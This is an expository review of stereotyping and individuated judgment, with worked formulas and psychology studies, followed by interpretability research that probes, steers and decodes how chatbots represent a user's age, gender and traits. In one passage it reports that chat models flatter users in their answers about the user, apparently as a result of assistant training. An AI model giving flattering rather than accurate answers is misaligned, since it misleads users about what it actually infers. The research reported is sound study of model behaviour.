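|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| Believes the group averages 20 | 32 | 50 | 68 | 80 |
| Keeps the evidence weight at 0.2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Scores each exercise 20 points too low | 44 | 50 | 56 | 60 |

A wrong mean causes the largest error at the start, and the error shrinks as the mean counts for less. The error from misreading is only 4 points after one exercise, but it grows to 20 points as Nadia comes to rely on scores that she has already marked down. By then her impression is at the individuated end of the continuum by the usual test, since it rests almost entirely on Walter's own work, but it is still wrong because of his age.

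A single judgment may not reveal which error produced it. After four exercises, Nadia would arrive at 50 whether she had the wrong mean or misread the code, and only more evidence could show which mistake she had made.

People can also give evidence too much weight. If Nadia rates Walter's skill at 80 after one good exercise, she has ignored what she knew about the group, and most students she judges this way will turn out less skilled than she thought.

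Categorizing can itself produce wrong means and wrong weights. Krueger and Clement (1994) discuss accentuation theory, according to which people underestimate differences within a category and exaggerate differences between categories. Nadia gets the wrong mean if she exaggerates the difference between old and young students, and her value of t is too small if she underestimates how much old men differ from each other. If she thinks t is 5 instead of 10, her evidence weight after four exercises is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and her estimate is 48 instead of 60.

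### How much people rely on the person

Experiments on people rarely supply m, t and s, so researchers usually can't say what the right answer was, but they can test whether a category has less influence as the personal evidence gets better.

In *Stereotypes and Tacit Inference*, Dunning and Sherman (1997) contrast two well-known results. Locksley and colleagues (1980) found that participants who knew only a person's sex expected men to be more assertive than women. After reading about a single relevant act, such as interrupting a student who was dominating a class discussion, participants rated men and women about the same. Krueger and Rothbart (1988), however, found that people judged a man who performed a given aggressive act to be more aggressive than a woman who performed it. Participants seemed to add the act to a baseline that was higher for men. When Krueger and Rothbart strengthened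 the personal evidence by describing someone who had consistently behaved the same way, the category no longer made a detectable difference.

The formula can accommodate both results. If two groups have different means, two people with the same record should get estimates that differ by (1 − w) times the difference between the means. With a difference of 10 points and the numbers from Nadia's class, the gap is 8 points after one observation and 2 after sixteen. A single observation can shrink the gap just as much if it is diagnostic enough, since one observation with a noise of 5 has the same evidence weight as sixteen with a noise of 20. Locksley's participants may have taken the interruption as very strong evidence, or they may have kept a gap too small for the experiment to detect.

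This explanation predicts that people will rely more on the category when personal evidence is weaker, but the findings conflict. According to *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences*, reviews of many studies find that a person's gender has a small but significant effect on how others judge them. The paper's first experiment made the personal information less diagnostic, but participants did not rely on gender any more than before. They still used gender stereotypes in their judgments, although the person's gender had little influence on the overall result.

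Rubinstein and Jussim report average effects from a large meta-analysis. Highly diagnostic personal information had an effect of r = 0.71 on judgments that participants stated directly, even when they also knew the person's category. The category had an effect of only r = 0.25 when participants knew nothing else. Squaring these correlations suggests that the personal information accounted for about half of the variation in judgments and the category for about 6 percent. These shares don't directly measure how much weight participants gave each kind of information, because they also depend on how different the experimenters made the people they described. A study that compares a brilliant applicant with a hopeless one will find a large effect of personal information even if participants give it little weight.

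People may also hide a stereotype when asked for their opinion, so researchers measure implicit judgments as well. The usual tool is the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort pictures and words into paired categories as fast as they can. Researchers subtract each participant's average time on the pairings that fit the stereotype from their average time on those that don't, then divide the difference by the standard deviation of all that participant's times. The result is called a D score, and it is positive when the participant was faster on the pairings that fit the stereotype.

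Rubinstein, Jussim and Stevens (2018) used explicit and implicit measures of stereotype bias in three studies. In the first, they varied how diagnostic the personal information was, and bias fell steadily on both measures as the information became more diagnostic. *Implicit Stereotype Intensification and Reversal* (2019) lists this study among those in which a small amount of personal information eliminated implicit bias. In their review, Rubinstein and Jussim more cautiously count it as a reduction that left a significant bias.

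The third study measured the effect of the personal evidence itself. Participants read college applications from two Black or two White applicants, one with excellent grades and test scores and one with poor ones. Since both applicants belonged to the same group, a stereotype couldn't explain why participants thought one was more intelligent. The strong applicant's advantage was 1.00 standard deviations on the implicit measure, and on the explicit measures it was 2.33 for estimated IQ, 3.45 for predicted grades and 3.69 for competence.

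The simplest reading is that good evidence changes what people say more than it changes their quick associations. But reaction times are noisy, which makes any effect on them look smaller, and participants may also have recognized the sensible answer and given it. The difference also isn't always as clear. In two similar studies that Rubinstein and Jussim pooled, the implicit effect was 1.40, between explicit effects of 1.24 and 2.03.

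Liking someone seems harder to change than beliefs about their traits. The review describes research by Navon and colleagues in which participants compared celebrities they presumably knew a lot about. Most of the 23 studies used pairs in which participants said they preferred the member of the stigmatized group, but in 13 of the 23, their reaction times favored the other celebrity. McConnell and colleagues found that implicit judgments of stigmatized people stayed negative whether participants had read about good or bad behavior.

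Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, list three conditions that influence how much of the category effect remains after people get personal information. Visual reminders of the group strengthen the effect, more diagnostic information weakens it, and personal information reduces stereotypes about things anyone can observe less than stereotypes that need some inference. In one of their own experiments on implicit judgments, the average D score for the stereotype was 0.12 for participants who knew only the category and −0.35 for those who had also read facts contradicting the stereotype, so the second group's associations had reversed. Nearly all the studies in this field test people right after they read a short description, so it isn't known whether such reversals last.

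### One act, two readings

Most of these studies give participants clear facts, such as a grade average, but misreading requires ambiguous information. Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993), in *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, gave participants ambiguous sentences, such as one about a person who hit someone annoying. As Dunning and Sherman recount, participants who thought the person was a construction worker imagined a punch thrown at a coworker, while those who thought the person was a housewife imagined something milder, such as spanking a naughty child.

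Participants then judged the construction worker to be more aggressive. But when the sentence specified what had happened, the stereotype no longer affected their judgments. In a third experiment, how participants imagined the act accounted for the stereotype's effect on their ratings. Kunda and Sherman-Williams concluded that all participants relied mainly on the personal information but interpreted it differently depending on the stereotype.

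This result allows a second interpretation of Krueger and Rothbart's finding. People who rate a man as more aggressive than a woman for the same act may be adding the act to a higher baseline, as in the formula, or they may be picturing a more violent act. Ratings of aggressiveness alone don't show which is happening.

Dunning and Sherman objected that Kunda and Sherman-Williams had asked participants to describe what they imagined, and that people might have imagined nothing if they hadn't been asked. So they tested memory instead. In their first study, ten students read 50 sentences on a screen for six seconds each. Sixteen could be interpreted using a stereotype, such as a sentence saying that a nun, or a rock musician, was unhappy about the amount of liquor at a party. After listing prime numbers for a minute, the students had to say which sentences on a new list they had already seen.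 On the new list, the liquor sentence specified a large or a small amount, which the original had not.

Ten students is a very small sample, but four more studies followed, and together they supported the prediction. People tended to falsely remember reading the version that fitted the stereotype, such as a nun upset by too much liquor or a rock musician upset by too little. The studies indicated that they filled in the detail while reading rather than while trying to remember. People who scored low on a test of sexism did this with gender stereotypes as much as people who scored high.

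Filling in a gap from a stereotype is sometimes reasonable. If construction workers who hit someone are more likely to punch than housewives who hit someone, the occupation is evidence about what happened. But a reader who later remembers the punch as a reported fact will treat it as independent evidence that the worker is aggressive, and so count the occupation twice. Additional ambiguous evidence then makes the reader more confident without improving the judgment.

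### Irrelevant details

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of relevant information on people's judgments, even though an irrelevant fact has an evidence weight of zero and should change nothing. They asked participants to predict, for example, how much electric shock a student would tolerate, given the student's major. Participants expected engineering students to tolerate more than music students, but adding personal details that were irrelevant to pain brought the two predictions closer together. Nisbett and colleagues called this the dilution effect.

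The useful information in that experiment was a category, so dilution can weaken a stereotype even without relevant evidence about the person. If Nadia learns only that Walter owns a dog and raises her estimate of his programming from 40 to 45, she has learned nothing about his programming, even though she seems to be moving towards the individuated end. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, found the same effect with voting. Participants' intention to vote for a candidate depended less on their attitude to the candidate's party after they read uninformative personal details. The effect was larger when the details were of a usually informative type.

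Researchers disagree on whether dilution is a mistake in weighing evidence. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the irrelevant details changed how well the person seemed to fit the category. An engineering student with untypical hobbies seems less like an engineer, so participants apply their expectations about engineers less strongly. By varying how typical the details were, they could produce dilution, remove it, or make predictions more extreme than they were without the details. Adjusting predictions this way may be sensible if a category has subgroups, because a detail unrelated to pain can still suggest what sort of engineering student someone is.

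*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* offers another explanation, that people usually assume whatever they are told is relevant. A participant who hears about a student's hometown may suppose that the experimenter had a reason to mention it. If an extra detail lowers a prediction, the second prediction may be too weak or the first may have been too strong, and comparing the two can't show which. The experiment in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* therefore used simple visual stimuli and asked participants to judge the strength of each piece of evidence, so that their answers could be checked against a correct value.

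Dilution is also less reliable when people revise a judgment one fact at a time, as in a conversation. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments that used draws from urns, where the proportions of colored balls determine exactly which draws are informative. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that uninformative draws moved people's probability estimates towards 0.5. LaBella and Koehler (2004) found no dilution when people revised their estimates step by step, and their participants mostly ignored the uninformative draws.

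Albertazzi and colleagues then ran a larger test with 379 participants, who reported over ten rounds how likely it was that one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each round's clue had a 0.45 probability of naming the guilty suspect, 0.30 of naming the innocent one, and 0.25 of naming neither, whoever was guilty. If both suspects were equally likely to be guilty at first, one clue naming a suspect should raise the probability of his guilt to 0.60, and three should raise it to 0.77. Participants knew the clue probabilities and saw a reminder of all earlier clues in every round, so forgetting can't explain their answers.

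After a useless clue, participants changed their answer 76 percent of the time, often going back to exactly 0.5 even if they had been fairly sure before. When the next informative clue arrived, they answered on average as if starting again from 0.5. The best-fitting rule for 37 percent of participants included such resets. That share was 22 percent in a version with urns and colored balls, and 9 percent in a version that kept the story but replaced each useless clue with a message that there was no new information.

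The last comparison suggests that the useless detail itself causes the dilution, since the story was the same and participants had an equal chance to reconsider. The experiment concerned two suspects rather than a social category, and the clues deliberately left out personal attributes. But it shows that dilution can occur in step-by-step judgments, at least when the irrelevant facts look like part of a story.

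### The dispute over accuracy

The formula relies on a category average, which is useful only if it is roughly right. Jussim, in *Stereotypes and Person Perception*, argues that it often is, citing dozens of studies that found moderate to high accuracy in stereotypes. He says people should usually ignore the stereotype when they have clear and relevant personal evidence, use both when that evidence is ambiguous or partial, and go by the stereotype, if it is accurate, when they have no personal evidence. He thinks the experiments show that people do approximately this.

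His main example is a study by Brodt and Ross (1998) at a college with a "preppie" dormitory, known for wealthy and conservative students, and a "hippie" one. Other students saw photographs of residents, learned which dormitory each lived in, and predicted their preferences, such as whether they would rather eat at a vegetarian restaurant or a hamburger joint. The predictions matched the residents' own answers 66 percent of the time when they followed the dormitory's reputation and 43 percent of the time when they went against it. If every question had two possible answers, following the reputation would have been right in 57 percent of the cases where students went against it.

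The result shows that an accurate stereotype can beat a guess from a photograph. It may not extend to categories such as race or age, since students can often choose a dormitory because they like the people in it, and a dormitory's reputation is easy to check. The students also had almost no personal evidence, and any roughly correct average helps in that situation.

The textbook chapter *Sexism and Stereotypes* takes the opposing view. It defines a stereotype as a set of beliefs generalized to all members of a group and concludes that, since nothing is true of all members, stereotypes are inherently problematic. This is a good objection to the belief that every old man is bad with computers, but it doesn't apply to the belief that old men in programming classes average 40 and vary by 10, which implies that many are better. Much of the dispute comes from this difference in definition. But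 people don't necessarily keep the variation in mind, and if accentuation theory is right, they tend to underestimate it. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* describes reliance on categories as generally functional but warns that the simplification has serious downsides.

Even when a stereotype is accurate on average, people can give it too much weight or let it change how they interpret an ambiguous act. Jussim points out that the biasing effect of stereotypes is among the smallest in social psychology and the effect of personal information among the largest. The studies behind that comparison often gave participants facts as plain as a test score, which left little room for misreading. In Kunda and Sherman-Williams's experiments, people did rely on personal information, but the stereotype affected their judgments by changing how they interpreted it.

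Jussim's claim that people are approximately rational also needs more evidence than most of the experiments provide. If a stereotype loses influence as evidence about the person improves, people are adjusting their judgments in the right direction. To show that they adjust by the right amount, researchers would have to know the real group averages and how reliable the evidence was, and compare the judgments with an estimate such as 48 or 60.

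### The objection from fairness

Many people think that even a correct use of group averages can be morally wrong, because people deserve to be judged on their own merits, a principle that Jussim describes and questions. The principle would rule out using the formula in cases like this one. Suppose Walter and a younger student have each averaged 70 on four exercises, and that younger students have a mean skill of 60 with the same variation. The best estimate is 55 for Walter and 65 for the younger student. If only one of them can have a place in the advanced class, Walter loses it because other old men perform worse on average, although his own record is just as good.

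Defenders of group inference can reply that ignoring age makes the estimates worse. After four exercises, the typical error for old men rises from 7.1 to 10 points. If a teacher admits students with unreliable high scores to a class, some of them won't be able to follow it.

But using the category doesn't improve accuracy for everyone. With the same numbers, it makes the estimate worse on average for any old man whose true skill is more than about 17 points from the group's mean, which is roughly one in twelve of them. The estimates are consistently too low for those far above the mean, who have the most to gain from the advanced class.

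Group averages can also be accurate because of earlier unfairness. If teachers expect little of old men and give them easier work, old men will learn less, and the low average will be accurate. Someone who uses that average to decide who gets harder work helps keep it accurate. The formula takes m as given, so it can't account for this.

A category isn't necessarily the right one to use just because its average is accurate. Walter is an old man, a former bank employee, and someone who signed up for an evening class, and each of these groups has its own average. Using all of them would usually give the most accurate estimate. If a question about Walter's career would have told a perceiver more than his age did, she can't defend using age alone by pointing out that the average for old men is correct.

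More evidence reduces the conflict between accuracy and fairness. After sixteen exercises with the same average of 70, the gap between Walter and the younger student is 4 points instead of 10. How much evidence to collect depends on the decision. Few people would mind if a bookseller guessed their taste from their age, since a bad guess does little harm and they can easily correct it. There is a stronger reason to collect more evidence when deciding a salary or a place in a class, especially because a student the teacher turns away after one exercise can't hand in the other fifteen.

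## Reading a user's category from a model's activations

Nadia could see that Walter was old, but a chatbot usually has to infer a user's age from text. Before researchers can ask how much weight a model gives to a user's category, they need to know whether it inferred one. Most have used probes to look for the inference in the model's activations.

### From conversations to a classifier

To train a user probe, researchers need conversations with users whose category they know. Real chat logs rarely include the user's category, so researchers often have a chatbot play the user. If they tell the chatbot to write as an older adult, they label the conversation "older adult".

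Researchers then train a classifier on each layer's activations and test it on conversations they held back. Some layers will do better than others by luck, so a researcher who reports only the best layer should choose it using one set of conversations and measure its accuracy on another.

Chen and colleagues published the best-known probes of this kind in 2024. They probed Meta's chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B for four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the users' messages in 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute.

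The researchers trained two probes for each user attribute. For the reading probe, they added a prompt asking the model about the user and recorded the activations after it. The reading probes were right in 94 to 98 percent of conversations. For the control probe, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's message. The control probes were slightly less accurate, at 91 to 96 percent. Steering the model with the control probes changed its answers.

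The added prompt may help a reading probe by making the model work out something it would otherwise have ignored. A control probe doesn't use that prompt, so its score is better evidence of what the model represents in ordinary conversations.

### What the wording gives away

A probe may only be detecting the user's words, and in *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg measured how far that could explain these scores. Garg took the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and described each one by its words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters. An ordinary classifier trained on these features gives the wording floor:

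| Attribute | Guessing the most common label | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The scores of all four reading probes fall within the 95 percent confidence interval of the wording score. The control probes all score below the wording score, though for gender the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Classifiers given only the user's messages did about as well as those given the whole conversation, so the cues were in what the role-played user wrote.

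Garg proposes comparing any probe score with two reference points. The floor F is the best score that a classifier can reach from a restricted description of the input, in this case its wording. The ceiling C is the best score that anyone could reach from everything the model received. The difference C − F is the headroom, and a probe with score P recovers this share of it:

U = (P − F) / (C − F)

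For categories, the scores are accuracies. For quantities such as a city's latitude, they are shares of the variance explained.

For gender, the reading probe's P is 0.94 and F is 0.92. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible value. That leaves a headroom of 0.08, so U is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25 (0.27 from Garg's unrounded figures). The probe seems to recover about a quarter of what the wording classifier missed. But the confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U would be 0.45 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. For the control probe, U is about −0.1. With so little headroom, a tiny error in either score changes U a lot, so Garg relies on comparing the raw scores instead.

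A probe's score is informative only on conversations with headroom, where a careful reader could infer the user's category but a word count could not. In role-played conversations, the words give the category away, so even a word count can identify it and a high score means little. In a real conversation about storing fabric, there may be no way to tell the user's age from the text, so a low score is little evidence that the probe is bad.

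Some probes do pass this test. Garg also looked at probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers could tell correct Spanish–English translations from wrong ones with 97 percent accuracy. A wording classifier trained on the same comparisons scored 49 percent, no better than guessing, so the probes weren't relying on wording they had learned from the number comparisons.

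A similar test for user probes would train them on one source of cues and test them on another. Garg did this for the wording classifier by training it on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing it on Llama-2-Chat's. The floor fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender, and Garg concluded that the classifier had relied partly on the style of the chatbot playing the user. This explains the gender result less well, because a wording classifier trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached just 0.77, so those conversations may contain weaker hints about gender. The lower floors would give a probe more room to outperform the wording classifier, but the published probe scores are for both sources combined.

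Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test in their 2025 follow-up. Without further training, probes trained on role-played conversations predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5 percent accuracy. Cues that depend on how a chatbot imagines women would probably not transfer so well. But this result should also be compared with a wording floor, the accuracy of a text classifier trained on the same role-play and tested on the same comments, because a word counter may do as well as a probe when a comment includes a phrase like "my husband."

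Garg's comparison means that high accuracy on these conversations is not evidence that Llama-2-Chat had a user model. Garg points out that it isn't evidence against one either, because the conversations were meant to reveal the category. The probes could have scored about 95 percent whether the chatbot had a detailed idea of its user or none at all.

### What steering adds

Steering experiments avoid this criticism because they test whether changing the activations changes the answer. In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues used probes to measure how a user's attributes affect the activations, and steering to measure how the activations affect the answer. Across 120 requests, steering had the same effects on the answers as giving the model information about the user in the prompt. When they gradually increased the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested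 also changed gradually.

Garg's result weakens the evidence that the activations contain an inference about the user, since that evidence rests on probe accuracy, but it doesn't affect the evidence that the activations influence the answer. The control probes can be useful for steering even though they classify users less accurately than word counts do, because a steering direction only has to change the answer as intended.

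The steering results show that these models contain directions that make them answer as if they had been told the user's category, but they don't establish that a few messages about sewing would move the activations far enough to change a salary figure.

A large enough push in any direction can also change what a model writes, so steering needs a comparison with random directions. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in three models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, steered it from one answer towards another, and counted how often the answer flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, they first used a standard method, steering along the difference between the average activations for the two answers. This flipped 21 percent of the answers, while a push of the same size in a random direction flipped 13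 percent.

Their own method flipped 78 percent. It uses two copies of the model. The first is given the conversation, and the second is given only a question about the user. A linear map compresses the first copy's activations to 128 numbers, and another adds the result to the second copy's activations. Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy answers as the model would if it had been given the conversation. All of the second copy's information about the user passes through the 128 numbers.

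Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since Holmov and colleagues trained the maps to change answers to this kind of question. The steering was also imprecise. Steering one attribute flipped the answers about the other twelve 37 percent of the time on average. Some of these flips could reflect stereotyping, for instance if the model associates being poorer with being less educated, and some could occur because steering disrupts the model's answers in general.

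The same study gives another reason to distrust probes trained on artificial cues. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts that began with an explicit or stereotypical cue to the user's category, as in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They evaluated the probes using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The probes trained on cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without added cues, where probes trained on such conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72.

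The labels for the conversations without added cues were the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. The low scores therefore mean that the cue-trained probes predicted these answers poorly, whether or not the answers were correct. The scores may differ for everyday chats, because more than half of the data was adversarial prompts.

Holmov and colleagues also found that the 128 numbers were similar for everyone. The average cosine similarity between a user's numbers and the overall average was about 0.9, which leaves only about 20 percent specific to the user. The overall average decoded as a benign, middle-income European man with no strong politics, though the model assigned high confidence only to "benign". So when a user reveals little, a probe may detect this default user rather than anything the model inferred from the conversation.

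### Impressions of warmth and competence

Besides categories, an impression contains traits, and Deas and McKeown looked for two, warmth and competence. They asked three small models with public weights to write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 words for warmth and 104 for competence, including words for a lack of either. Each model wrote ten messages for each word and ten for each order of every pair of a warmth word and a competence word, 274,830 messages in all. Each model then read its own messages, and Deas and McKeown used probes to try to recover whether the user was meant to be warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

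The best probes had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.90 for warmth and 0.75 to 0.85 for competence, usually around the middle layers or earlier. In most layers, the probes beat a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a message contains. That classifier did much better on warmth than on competence. Cold messages tend to use different words from warm ones, while messages from "incompetent" users differ more in style. In one example, a user who is "caring" and "unintelligent" writes about "computors" and "email stuf".

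A bag of words handles such spellings badly because it treats every misspelling as a new word. Garg's stronger baseline uses runs of characters, which would catch many of these misspellings. The probes' lead on competence might therefore shrink if Deas and McKeown compared the probes with that baseline.

They also asked the models directly, "What is your impression of me?", and offered a positive and a negative answer. The answers matched the intended trait 48 to 52 percent of the time for warmth and 52 to 57 percent for competence, where chance is 50 percent. When they presented the same message as a text by someone else, these rates rose to 62 to 81 percent for warmth and 60 to 65 percent for competence. The models could evidently infer more from the messages than their answers to the direct question showed. Versions without chat training were also inconsistent but didn't always lean towards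 positive answers, so the chat models' flattery may come from assistant training.

To see whether these impressions are related to how models treat users, Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the first messages of 2,000 real conversations. A much larger Llama model rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. In all three models, messages that scored higher on warmth or competence got higher-rated answers. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.6 to 2.9 times as high at a warmth score of 1 as at 0, depending on the model, and about 1.4 to 2.5 times as high for competence. Answers to the messages that seemed most competent contained about 30 to 50 percent as many hedging words as answers to those that seemed least competent.

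These are correlations, and the analysis controlled only for the length of the message and the answer. A vague question may get both a low competence score from the probe and a hedged answer simply because it is vague. Steering the model along the competence direction while keeping the message the same would help show whether the model's representation of the user's competence affects how much it hedges.

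The probes were also compared on pairs of texts that differed mainly in dialect, with one version in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. That version scored significantly lower on competence and, to a lesser extent, on warmth. A stereotype could explain this if the models associated the dialect with a group and that group with incompetence. But the models had used a lot of informal language in their "incompetent" messages, and some of it overlaps with features of the dialect, so the probes may have responded to those features rather than to a category.

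### Why a category probe can't place a model on the continuum

Suppose one chatbot represents Walter only as an old man, while another represents him as someone who wrote payroll software for a bank, writes elegant code, skips meetings and is old. An age probe could classify him correctly in both chatbots, because a detailed representation of a person almost always reveals the person's categories. A successful probe is therefore compatible with either end of the continuum between category-based and individuated impressions.

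Category-based and individuated impressions differ in how much the category affects a judgment. Walter's age can be equally easy to read from the activations whether the model gives his own work a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 as evidence.

A probe trained on four age groups also can return only those four labels, or a probability for each. If the model replaces "old man" with "retired programmer" after Walter mentions his career, the probe has no label for the new category. Its output may not change, since retired programmers are usually old too. If the probability of "older adult" does fall, the model may have recategorized Walter or started to represent him as an individual, or the new words may have affected the probe's output without changing the model's impression of him.

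Chen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with gender. Their data originally included non-binary users, but they removed the category because the generated conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. As a result, their probe can only classify a non-binary user as a man or a woman.

Using more attributes helps somewhat. Holmov and colleagues used 13, including the user's interaction style and trust in AI. But researchers still have to choose the attributes in advance, and they are unlikely to think of one like "never tests his code".

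### Open-ended descriptions

*LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, introduced a method that replaces the classifier with a second language model, called a decoder, which answers questions about the first model's activations. Because the decoder produces text, a researcher can ask what the activations encode about the user without listing the possible answers.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to read how two Llama models represent their users. They wrote system prompts that each revealed one of 80 user attributes, such as how often the user exercises. Each prompt was followed by a user's question whose answer depends on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day. They call the value assumed in an answer the model's revealed belief, and they kept only the cases in which the answer showed that the model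 had assumed the right value.

The decoder started as a copy of the model under study. It received the activations from the user's question in place of ordinary tokens, and learned to answer questions about the attribute. Choi and colleagues left out the system prompt's activations so that the decoder couldn't read the attribute from them.

They then tested the smaller model's decoder on real conversations with people who had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder gave the right gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender did. A readout of a user model should track the model's belief in this way, even when the belief is wrong.

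To find out which gender the model assumed, Choi and colleagues had it write an invented Wikipedia infobox and an invented obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. Other requests biased the result. Stories about the user, for example, almost always had a woman as the main character. They found no suitable requests for other attributes or for the larger model, so the 73 percent applies only to gender in the small model.

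They also changed the activations until the decoder's prediction changed, and checked whether the model's behavior also changed. This worked well for gender with a decoder that read every layer. A decoder that read only one middle layer identified attributes about as well, but changing the activations to alter its prediction had much less effect on the model's behavior. So changing an attribute where a decoder can read it may not change what the model tells the user.

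Choi and colleagues scored the decoder with multiple-choice questions, although it can also answer open questions. Their results show that it can pick a gender or a country from a list, but not how accurately it would describe a user without a list of options.

A decoder also makes it harder to rule out the conversation's wording as the source of a correct answer. The decoder is itself a language model, so if it can recover the word "grandchildren" from the activations, it can infer the user's age by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that decoders can exploit shortcuts, so a good answer doesn't prove that the decoder faithfully analyzed the activations. The baseline for a decoder should therefore be a language model that reads the conversation and answers the same questions.

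Choi and colleagues asked the model directly, which is close to such a floor. This often worked well, but less so for gender. When asked directly, the larger model got the user's gender right in only 26 percent of real conversations, or 6 percent with multiple choice. The decoder got it right in 47 percent. But a model may avoid telling users their gender even when it has inferred it. Deas and McKeown's results suggest that the same model would do better if asked about the writer of a text, which would raise the floor and make the comparison fairer.

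Later methods are more general. The decoder in *Activation Oracles* (2025) accepts activations from any layer together with any question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that the decoder's developers acknowledge it often answers even when its confidence is low. A detailed description of a user could therefore be partly guesswork. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts before the decoder answers. The encoder can't tailor the list to the question because it doesn't see the question. In tests, the method accurately recovered user attributes.

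*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses no questions or labels. One part describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), doesn't itself require the description to relate to the activation's meaning. Other parts of the training keep the English fluent, but a fluent sentence about a user could still work mainly as a code that identifies the activation.

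Even an accurate description wouldn't show where the impression came from. If a decoder describes a user named Janet as a gentle nurse, "gentle" may come from something she wrote or from the stereotype of nurses. A researcher could compare her with a second nurse who has written about being brusque with patients. If the decoder describes both as gentle, the model is probably relying on the stereotype, unless the word came from the decoder rather than the model.

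## When a user's words contradict the stereotype

Conversations with conflicting evidence can help show whether a chatbot stereotypes Walter, which an age probe doesn't reveal. When Walter's payroll career didn't fit the first category Nadia put him in, she looked for a better one. Researchers can create a similar conflict for a language model by having a user state one identity and then discuss topics that people associate with another group.

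### Six rounds of stereotypical topics

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built 14,000 conversations from templates. A simulated user greets the model and then asks for advice in six rounds, each about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. In some greetings, the user states their age group, gender, race or income level, and in others they state none of these. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. In a clash, the user states that they belong to one group but asks about topics stereotypical of another.

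The researchers tested three small chat models with public weights: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes on the greetings alone, with an extra class for greetings that contain no information about the user. To apply a probe later in a conversation, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded which class the probe predicted. They averaged the results over each model's last five layers.

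At the same point they measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word. If "man" has a lower surprisal than "woman", the model assigns "man" a higher probability as the next word. They also asked the models about the user directly ("What is my gender?") and indirectly, for instance by requesting a story about the user's favorite hobby. They then used a keyword search to find which groups appeared in the answers.

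When the greeting revealed nothing, stereotypical topics strongly affected some probes. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. Llama's figure rose from 0 to 24.6 percent, and OLMo's stayed at 0.

The models rarely stated such a guess when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2.4 percent of answers. Llama's answers to indirect questions mentioned an Asian identity 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent after neutral topics. Gemma's did so only 0.2 percent of the time, although its probe had classified nearly every user as Asian. The keyword search may explain part of this difference, because it misses a story about the Lunar New Year that doesn't name a group.

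The clashes over gender gave these results after six rounds, in percent:

| Model | Stated gender | Topics | Probe: stated gender, neutral topics | Probe: stated gender, clash | Probe: stereotyped gender, clash | Direct answer: stated gender, clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Woman | Male | 98.9 | 69.0 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemma | Man | Female | 99.8 | 55.8 | 41.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama | Woman | Male | 91.2 | 55.0 | 38.6 | 97.6 |
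| Llama | Man | Female | 92.8 | 60.6 | 28.6 | 80.8 |
| OLMo | Woman | Male | 8.9 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| OLMo | Man | Female | 81.2 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Llama's probe therefore assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Gemma's probe also misclassified race. When users had said they were Black and then discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics, it classified them as Hispanic 74.2 percent of the time and as Black only 23.9 percent. For women who discussed stereotypically male topics, OLMo's probe nearly always chose "non-binary" or "no information", and it did so about as often when the topics were neutral. Its low error rates therefore aren't evidence that the model retained what users had said.

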